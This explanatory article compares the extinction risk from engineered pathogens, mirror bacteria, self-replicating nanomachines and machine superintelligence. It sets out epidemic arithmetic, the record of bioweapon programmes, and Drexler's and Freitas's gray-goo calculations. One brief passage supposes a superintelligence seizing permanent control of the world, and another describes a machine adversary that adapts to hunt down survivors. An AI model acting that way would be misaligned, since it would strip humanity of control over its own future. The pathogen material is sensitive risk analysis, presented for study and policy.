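# Extinction risk from superintelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology compared

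## The three technologies and what extinction would require

Researchers on human extinction have discussed machine superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology and synthetic biology together since about 2000. The first two do not exist yet. Researchers worry that a mature version of one of these technologies could kill every human being, and that the knowledge needed to build it cannot be withdrawn once published. How the three rank depends on both points.

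Synthetic biology is the design and construction of genes, genomes and organisms, including ones not found in nature. Biologists can already make stretches of DNA to order and use them in living cells, and farmers have grown engineered crops since the 1990s, but nobody can design a complex organism from scratch and expect it to live. The product that has most alarmed biologists is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone, reports that a group of leading scientists called in 2024 for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria.

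Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The physicist Richard Feynman sketched the idea in a 1959 lecture, and the engineer Eric Drexler popularized it in the 1980s with his book *Engines of Creation*. It is different from the nanomaterials in today's sunscreens and coatings, which manufacturers make in bulk by ordinary chemistry. Nobody has built the machines, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, who call the technology "atomically precise manufacturing", class it with technologies that exist only in theory.

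A machine superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. No such system exists, though AI systems already beat people at many particular tasks. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a growing number of research leaders think artificial general intelligence (a system with broad abilities at or above the human level) is feasible within decades or even years. Many also think such a system is highly unlikely to wipe out humanity.

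### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies. Some surveys also count a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction.

Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. He describes four classes of existential risk, in which humanity may die out, survive but never reach technological maturity, reach maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reach a good form and then ruin it. If a machine superintelligence took permanent control of the world and kept a few million people alive under it, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction, and it need not involve killing anyone.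 A ranking by existential risk can therefore differ from one by extinction risk, usually by placing superintelligence higher, because a plague or a swarm of nanomachines has no obvious way to rule over survivors.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than the species *Homo sapiens*. If machines replaced people altogether, humans would be extinct in the ordinary sense, but intelligent life from Earth would continue. Whether that was a catastrophe would depend on what the machines were like.

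A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Definitions vary but often require that more than 10% of people die within five years. Some global catastrophes could lead to extinction, but most would not.

How much the distinction matters is partly an ethical question. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent the lives of everyone who could live in the next billion years. A reader who gives no weight to people not yet born can reject that conclusion and still want to know which technology is most likely to kill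 everyone.

One more term: an information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or let someone cause it.

### How the three came to be grouped

The grouping owes much to *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy (2000) in the April issue of *Wired*. Joy, who was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and no opponent of technology, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were making humans an endangered species. He contrasted them with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. The new technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and so individuals and small groups could come to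 hold a power that only states had held before. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories.

Joy saw self-replication as the other feature the three technologies shared. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism, a molecular machine or an intelligent robot might copy itself, so a small release or accident could grow without further effort by anyone.

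He rejected defensive shields as either unachievable or as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only alternative he saw was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, later written into a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He admitted that verifying relinquishment would be much harder for technologies with commercial uses. But he saw no way to repair a mistake, since ideas, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied".

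The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had prompted Joy's alarm, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He argued that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course.

Parts of the essay are dated. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but after twenty-six it has not happened. The features he thought the three technologies shared also fit them unevenly. Self-replication is central to a plague and to runaway molecular machines, but the usual argument about superintelligence depends on the system's goals and capabilities, and would hold even if there were only one copy. Today's most capable AI systems also need enormous data centres to train, so knowledge alone is not yet enough to build them. Joy's question of what happens when information is the scarce ingredient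 of a weapon is still relevant, though.

Two years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* gave the grouping an academic form. It listed ways in which intelligent life on Earth could end in a sudden disaster, in rough order of probability. The first six were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the world being a computer simulation that somebody switches off, a badly programmed superintelligence, a genetically engineered biological agent, and an accident with nanotechnology. Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm assertion, and later rankings look very different. His reasons overlap with Joy's. He thought the means of attack looked easier to develop than a defence, and that regulators would have no rare isotopes or conspicuous factories to watch. He also doubted that anyone could contain the results of open research in biotechnology or nanotechnology, however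 grave the danger.

By 2013 the three technologies were routinely grouped together. Bostrom wrote in a paper that year that the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, and that most of the biggest risks seem to lie in future technological breakthroughs. His examples were advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, his research centre at Oxford, gives synthetic biology, nanotechnology weaponry and machine superintelligence as examples. It also lists other risks, including nuclear arms races, climate change and permanent totalitarianism, and adds that some of the largest risks may be ones that nobody has thought of.

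The Future of Humanity Institute opposed stopping all technological progress. It argued that some technologies reduce the risks from others or from nature. An attempt to halt everything would probably fail, and if only some countries gave up a technology, the total risk might rise. A permanent failure to develop advanced technology would also be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never realise its potential. This last reason depends on the broad definition of existential catastrophe, so someone concerned only with extinction need not accept it. The institute's disagreement with Joy is narrower than it looks, because the institute thought it made sense to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons, and Joy never proposed stopping them all.

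### What the long survival of humanity proves

Asteroids and volcanoes have caused mass extinctions, but humanity has survived natural hazards for a very long time. The case for looking to future technology usually starts from this record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to estimate how high the natural risk could be.

If natural causes of every kind, known and unknown, give humanity a constant extinction rate of μ per year, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. If we count from the origin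 of the genus *Homo*, some two million years ago, the second bound drops to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three bounds are roughly 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

An obvious objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can do the calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that a species must pass some step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction rates were high, the few species lucky enough to reach that step would mostly have reached it early, and would look back on a shorter history than ours. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias always loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if the step takes close to 200,000 years and has almost no chance of happening sooner, which they find implausible. Their bounds also agree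 with the fossil record of other mammals and with the frequency of mass extinctions.

None of this applies to a technology our ancestors did not face. In the formula, *t* is the number of years people have lived with the hazard. For molecular nanotechnology and machine superintelligence, *t* is zero, and e^0 is 1 whatever the value of μ, so our survival record is equally compatible with a negligible risk and an enormous one. Genetic engineering is about fifty years old. By the same one-in-ten standard, fifty years of survival exclude only a yearly extinction risk above about 4.5%, and even that bound assumes that the techniques of the 1970s were as dangerous as future ones.

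Nuclear weapons show how quickly a new hazard could exceed natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If we assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that this is more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes.

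Without a record, we can only estimate the risk by arguing about how the technology would work, and such arguments can contain mistakes. Bostrom points out that when an analysis puts the risk very low, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of a crucial error, in which case the risk is really one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a reason to distrust very small estimates for any of the three technologies, but it doesn't show that the risks are large.

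### The arithmetic of survivors

Extinction is much harder to bring about than the phrase "kills almost everyone" suggests. The table starts from a world population of 8 billion.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

Reducing the world's population from 8 billion to 5,000 means dividing it by ten a little more than six times. A cause that kills 99.99% of people divides it by ten four times, leaving 800,000. It would still have to kill more than 99% of these survivors, who would be the people hardest to kill. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, which is one division by ten, on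 two continents.

Nobody knows precisely how small a surviving population could be and still recover. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation who led a study of whether AI could exterminate humanity, gave a figure of "a few thousand people" in a 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, but did not say how he derived it. The threshold of 5,000 used in surveys is of similar size. The evidence from prehistory is disputed. Some researchers have argued that the human population shrank to a small remnant around the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago, in which case our existence would show that a remnant can recover. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological work showing that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most of the great apes show no similar collapse at that time.

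A head count is a crude measure. Five thousand people in one fertile valley have better prospects than a hundred groups of fifty on different continents who do not know of one another. Survivors of an industrial society might also lack the skills to live without it, and Bostrom left open whether humans reduced to Stone Age conditions would be any more resilient than other animals. The threshold of 5,000 is best read as a convention for "probably too few", since the true minimum could well be higher or lower.

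### Five tests for a cause of extinction

The same arithmetic shows what a technology would have to do. If a cause reaches a share *r* of people and kills a share *k* of those it reaches, the share who survive is 1 − *rk*. To bring 8 billion people down to 5,000, both the share who are never reached and the share who live through exposure must be below about one in 1.6 million. The first two tests are therefore reach and lethality, and a technology must pass both. An agent that kills everyone exposed to it but misses one person in ten thousand leaves 800,000 alive. Reach looks harder to achieve, because people live on remote islands, in polar stations and aboard submarines, and others would isolate themselves once they knew of the danger. Vermeer's team thought a pandemic was a plausible extinction threat but named the communities that would isolate themselves as the key limitation.

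Lethality need not mean quick death. Sterility would do, or the loss of whatever people eat.

Whether a hazard causes extinction depends partly on how long it lasts, because people who have isolated themselves can survive one that fades before their supplies run out. The Future of Humanity Institute proposed a staffed underground refuge with stores for a decade or more. To kill all its occupants, a hazard would have to last longer than a decade or ruin the land they return to.

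People also respond to threats by developing vaccines, closing borders, switching machines off and growing food in new ways. To cause extinction, a threat must withstand countermeasures for as long as anyone capable of devising them is alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins treat this as a separate condition: humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would have to prove insufficient. Warning time matters a great deal, as does whether defenders can use the same technology.

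The last test is whether anything pursues the survivors, and it can change the results of all the others. A cause that kills 99% of people once leaves 80 million alive. If it could strike again with the same effect, a second round would leave 800,000, a third 8,000 and a fourth 80. Processes without intent rarely work like this, because people who escape the first round usually do so for a reason, such as immunity or distance, that also protects them in the second. An enemy that notices who is left and adapts, whether a machine or a group of people determined to finish the killing, does not face the same limit.

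Nuclear war is a useful benchmark because the weapons exist and researchers have modelled their effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine caused by darkened skies, which would leave about 3 billion alive. Vermeer's team concluded that even launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely not cause extinction, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Nuclear weapons thus seem unable to reach everyone, and once they have all been used, nothing is left to target the survivors.

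## Synthetic biology: how an engineered organism could threaten everyone

An infectious organism travels with the people it infects, so it can reach places that no warhead would. The influenza of 1918 spread to nearly every human community in the world, decades before mass air travel. But it killed only a few per cent of people. To threaten everyone, an engineered organism would have to be far more lethal and spread at least as widely.

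### From capability to catastrophe

Five things would have to happen in turn for an engineered organism to cause a catastrophe. Someone with the necessary skill would have to intend one or blunder into it. They would need an organism capable of causing it. The organism would have to get out into the world and spread to almost everyone, and the response would have to fail. The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it. If each step had a one in ten chance, the catastrophe would have a one in 100,000 chance.

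Most of those who could start such a catastrophe would have no motive to. A government that released a contagious agent able to kill everyone would be killing its own citizens. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest, many forecasters saw little strategic value in biological weapons of any kind, according to Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. They argued that attackers cannot aim these weapons, that developing them is hard and expensive, and that other weapons are more effective. Some forecasters saw exceptions, such as a state without nuclear weapons that wanted a deterrent, or a group that wanted everyone dead. The organisers kept extinction from pathogens out of the forecasters' discussions because they worried about information hazards, so these arguments come from questions about much smaller attacks.

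A pathogen could escape by accident, without anyone intending harm. Such a pathogen is unlikely to have been designed to kill as many people as possible, although some researchers have made viruses more transmissible or more lethal in order to study them.

The next difficulty is obtaining a pathogen that could threaten everyone. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) notes that no existing disease combines the worst known levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to countermeasures and global reach. Each extreme exists on its own. Untreated rabies, for example, is almost always fatal, and chickenpox can reach over 95% of a population. Natural selection is unlikely to combine them all, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly often has less time to spread. Biotechnology might one day let someone do so, but forecasters in the tournament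 disagreed about how hard that would be. The work also requires practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey, though AI systems may come to supply some of it.

Attackers must obtain a biological agent and then infect people with it, and they have often failed at one step or the other. Even after a successful release, most pathogens would fail to reach everyone or to kill everyone they reached.

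### Why a deadly epidemic leaves survivors

Two numbers describe how bad an epidemic can get. The basic reproduction number, written R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die. (News reports often give the case fatality rate instead, which counts only diagnosed cases and so looks worse when many infections are mild.)

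An epidemic grows while each infected person infects more than one other, and shrinks once that number falls below one. That number falls as the epidemic proceeds because more of the people a patient meets have already had the disease. With an R₀ of 2, growth stops when half the population is no longer susceptible. The epidemic infects more people as it shrinks, but ends before reaching everyone. If everyone mixes evenly, the share *s* who are never infected satisfies *s* = e^(−R₀(1−*s*)).

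| R₀ | Share never infected | Out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 480 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,400 |

The last row is worrying because the usual estimates for measles, the most infectious disease known, run from 12 to 18. On this model, a disease that spread like measles and killed everyone it infected would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

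But the model assumes even mixing, which leaves out the isolated communities most likely to survive. R₀ also describes spread among people who haven't changed their behavior. If people cut their contacts by 80%, an R₀ of 15 becomes an effective value of 3, and 480 million people escape infection, still assuming even mixing.

Lethality also falls short of what extinction would require, and some people may carry rare genetic resistance to almost any pathogen. The worst population collapses on record came when several European diseases arrived at once among peoples with no immunity to them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite estimates that the Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. Losing 98% of the world's population today would leave 160 million people.

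Disease has driven other species extinct, most of them amphibians. The only mammal Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention is a rat on Christmas Island. The rat is a poor guide to what would happen to people because a species confined to one island has nowhere to escape to.

### The record of attacks and accidents

States have put far more effort into biological weapons than anyone else. According to histories cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, there were seven state programmes before 1945 and nine between then and 1994, and at least one was running in most years of the last century. The Soviet programme lasted until 1992, twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention, and produced agents that were more virulent, harder to treat and harder to diagnose than their natural forms. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity's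 existence, but they warn that a state could be tempted to try, as a deterrent, if the convention broke down.

The same histories record 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used, or may have used, biological weapons. The best documented are Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War. These attacks caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

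Accidents are harder to count because the origin of an outbreak is often uncertain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures include a release of anthrax that killed at least 66 people, which matches the 1979 escape from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk. The organisers of the XPT planned to count an outbreak as a fraction of a laboratory escape if experts could not agree on its origin, and gave Covid as an example.

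Criminals and terrorists have done much less damage. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific lists 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats. The 24 crimes caused one death. The only terrorist incident that caused any deaths was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States.

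Very few groups have wanted mass death for its own sake. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons specifically to cause human extinction. Its attempts to use them failed, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical weapon. A group called R.I.S.E. hoped to protect nature by killing most, but not all, of humanity. The Gaia Liberation Front published arguments for human extinction and suggested using engineered viruses to cause it.

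The few people who wanted human extinction were not among those who had the means to cause it. This may not last, because the number of people who can do the work grows as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier.

### Estimates of the extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three ways. The first used an informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The survey question was directly relevant, but the participants had no training in estimating probabilities, and people who attend such a conference may well be more worried than other experts.

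Their second method starts from research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research. The result is a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8% worldwide. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

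The third method extrapolates from past violence. The death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is *x*^(−α). For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, α is about 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. The formula gives an attack a 0.0014% chance of killing more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, and assuming that one in ten attacks on that scale ends in extinction, the yearly risk is about 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war uses an α of 0.41 and one new war every two years. If biological weapons were responsible for a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and a tenth of those ended in extinction, the yearly risk would be about 0.5 in a million.

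| Method | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics only | not asked | 2% (by 2100) |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from war and terrorism | 0.5 to 1.4 in a million | 0.005% to 0.014% |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. One reason is that the survey's participants could take future technology into account, while the other two methods extrapolate from past events. Another is that each calculation contains a step for which there is no evidence. If one research pandemic in 100 ended in catastrophe, instead of one in 10,000, the top of the second range would rise to 0.8% a century, not far below the survey's figure.

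The power-law estimate is just as sensitive, because it extrapolates from small attacks to one that kills 5 billion people. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the estimate would be about nine times lower.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the two lower estimates as conservative because neither allows for technology that would put advanced weapons within many people's reach. Leaving that out does make the estimates lower, but the assumption that one in ten attacks with 5 billion deaths would go on to kill everyone else seems high. The true risk could therefore be lower than these estimates, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves say could be wrong by orders of magnitude in either direction.

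They wanted the numbers for comparing ways to spend money, which needs less precision. Even on their lowest estimate, reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity, counting everyone who might live over the next 1.6 million years. When they discounted future lives, reducing extinction risk was no longer worth funding over basic health care on the two lower estimates, but it was still more cost-effective than measures against small attacks.

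### What defence would require

The last step to consider is the response to an outbreak. In *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) asked whether the United States could keep functioning through three kinds of outbreak. They assumed near-worst-case pathogens that killed everyone they infected, though they doubted that such organisms are biologically plausible. They also assumed a nearly perfect response, with immediate government action and full public compliance.

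| Pathogen | Why it is hard to stop | Defence proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Spreads through the air quicker than anyone can make a vaccine | Respirators for vital workers and air cleaning in their workplaces |
| Silent | Infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms | Daily genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten major airports and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers, as well as the defences above |
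| Saturating | Multiplies and persists in the environment | Shelters with filtered air, and fully enclosed suits |

The calculation for the fast pathogen starts with the roughly 16 million Americans whose work keeps food, water and power supplied. If infections doubled every 3.43 days, as Covid infections did in the Chinese province of Hubei after the lockdown of January 2020, the number of infected vital workers would grow from one to 8 million, half the total, in about 23 doublings, or 79 days. The government's target, which Patel and colleagues call ambitious, is to deliver a vaccine to everybody 130 days after the first death. They conclude that the country would need to hold out with equipment it had already stockpiled, including air cleaners that remove or inactivate about 92% of the airborne pathogens in a room each hour.

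The calculation leaves out some things that would slow the epidemic, such as the falling number of people left to infect. It also leaves out workers who stay at home from fear or to look after their families, and officials who hesitate. Equipment is also a problem, since China and the United States make most of the world's respirators and even disposable ones ran short during Covid (*Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, 2025). Early warning may be least useful against highly transmissible pathogens, where it matters most. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) found that environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest but lost its advantage when a pathogen was highly transmissible.

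All this concerns whether the United States, a country of 340 million people, could keep functioning. If it could not, famine might kill many people the disease had not. Extinction would require the defences to fail for everyone everywhere. A stock of respirators far too small to keep the country running could still protect several thousand people. Against a fast or silent pathogen, they would only need to hold out until a vaccine arrived or the disease ran out of hosts.

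People sheltering from a saturating pathogen would have no such end date, because the pathogen would still be in the soil and water when they came out. Patel and colleagues could propose only that someone start building and testing shelters. The main candidate for such a pathogen is a mirror bacterium.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It could only come from a laboratory, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all of these molecules at once.

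In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to this work in *Science*. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates, and that some members had spent years working towards the technology. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) say in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical of the danger at first.

They argue that mirror bacteria could evade the immune system because it recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria get through the skin, lungs and gut all the time, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply inside the body until they killed the host. The same weakness seems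 to exist in other animals and in plants.

Mirror bacteria might also evade predators for a similar reason. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them. Mirror bacteria could also live on nutrients that have no handedness, which are common enough in many environments. Adamala and colleagues compare them to an invasive species with few natural enemies.

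If Adamala and colleagues are right, a mirror bacterium would meet some conditions for causing human extinction that an ordinary plague does not. People could catch it from soil, water or animals, so avoiding other people would not be enough. It could keep spreading after killing its hosts, so the usual trade-off between lethality and transmission would hardly limit it. It might outlast the supplies in any refuge, and its attacks on crops and livestock could ruin the land the occupants would return to. Its constant presence would expose survivors repeatedly, though it would not deliberately pursue them. Adamala and colleagues doubt that mirror antibiotics or resistant crops could protect more than a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across the whole living world.

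People also have more reason to make a mirror bacterium than most other dangerous organisms. Someone could make one out of curiosity, or to manufacture drugs, believing they could contain it. Adamala and colleagues considered a safeguard in which the bacteria are engineered to depend on substances found only in a laboratory, but concluded that the bacteria might evolve a way round it and that other people could make versions without it.

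They did not predict extinction, but they say they cannot rule out lethal infection across "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". That is far short of killing all but one person in 1.6 million, and people who could grow food inside sealed shelters might survive. But this is the only case in synthetic biology where scientists have described a mechanism that might reach everyone, last indefinitely and defeat the response.

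### Objections and distance

Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so the case that one would be dangerous rests entirely on inference from molecules and ordinary bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), who oppose making mirror organisms, argue in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that the immune system would not be wholly defenceless, because some ordinary bacteria have coats containing mirror-form amino acids and the body can make antibodies against them. They add that people probably could not rely on this partial response to survive.

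Imperiale and Casadevall also raise a more speculative doubt. Biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes in the laboratory, and some of these might already be mirror organisms. If so, the living world may be able to cope with them. They stress that there is no evidence for this.

A mirror bacterium might also be bad at living on Earth. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article in The Straits Times, notes that it would start at a metabolic disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, British government advisers thought that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also hinder some of the ways in which bacteria infect cells. Any of these objections might be decisive for a particular strain. It is harder to see how they could rule out every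 strain that somebody might design, and the harm from being wrong would be very large.

Adamala and colleagues thought in 2024 that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. The Think Global Health article estimated 10 to 30 years. Chemists can already make long mirror-image strands of DNA and RNA and large working mirror proteins, but nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts.

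### The response since 2024

Scientific bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. The British government's science office called an expert meeting in January 2025, and the meeting notes record that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life existed. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and in September 2025 Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations, as *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) describes a symposium in Tokyo where Japanese synthetic-cell researchers discussed regulation.

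Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, argue for weighing the opportunities as well as the risks, citing more stable medicines and long-term information storage. But most of the benefits come from the molecules, which chemists can make without a living organism. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on mirror-molecule research that isn't aimed at creating an organism.

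Imperiale and Casadevall made much the same distinction using three questions they first wrote for risky virus research. The questions are whether the work is needed to protect humanity from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed the benefits and risks, and whether researchers can minimise the risks. Mirror molecules largely pass. Mirror organisms fail the first question because there are other ways to make the molecules. They fail the third because the strictest laboratory containment is impractical for industrial production, and even a remote chance of escape matters if the consequence is existential.

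In July 2026, RAND published a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, explains that RAND rejects the usual approach of adjusting rules as a technology develops because there would be few reliable early warnings, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded. RAND calls for the United States to work openly with China in particular, since a ban among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to avoid.

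The United States government issued a policy against dangerous research in the life sciences on 28 July 2026. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy prohibits seven categories of experiment, and that a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy also covers research that the United States funds abroad, but it cannot bind laboratories that other governments fund.

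## Nanotechnology: self-replicating machines and new weapons

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because it could multiply where almost nothing could eat it. Eric Drexler described a mechanical version of that danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could digest almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

### Drexler's assembler

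Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Drexler proposed using machines to bring the reacting molecules together. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of an assembler, a factory smaller than a living cell. Conveyors would bring small groups of atoms to a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm would press each group into place, and a chemical reaction would bond it to the growing structure. A tape made from a bumpy polymer would carry the instructions, much as punched paper tape did for early computers. Drexler assumed a speed of a million atoms per second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules.

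An assembler could build many things from suitable instructions, including another assembler. To copy itself, it would need several arms, a tape reader, equipment for processing chemicals and a simple computer. Drexler estimated that these parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Bacteria divide about as fast in good conditions.

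Each copy can also build copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2³⁶, or more than 68 billion, after ten hours. If only the original machine built copies, it would make 36 in that time.

The same arithmetic gives the time the machines would need to consume all life on Earth. Suppose the first machine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg and all life weighs about 10¹⁵ kg. The machines must increase their mass by a factor of 10³⁰, which takes about 100 doublings. At 1,000 seconds each, that is about 28 hours. Starting with a machine a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings, or less than three hours. There would also be little to notice for most of that time, since ten hours before the end all the machines together would weigh less than 20 tonnes.

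This calculation assumes that the machines always have energy and materials within reach and never overheat. Drexler pointed out that a replicator in a bottle of chemicals stops copying itself when the chemicals run out, but he still warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". People in the field called this danger the gray goo problem.

### What would slow the machines down

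Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first quantitative study of the problem, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), in the weeks after Bill Joy's essay appeared. He used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of the environment by such machines. He considered a machine smaller and faster than Drexler's, with 70 million atoms, that could copy itself in 100 seconds. He estimated the world's biomass at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon, so machines built mainly from carbon could reach a total mass of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. With nothing to slow them, they would reach that mass in about two hours.

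Distance would be the first limit on how fast self-replicating machines could spread. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Distance would therefore slow an accidental release much more than a well-prepared attack.

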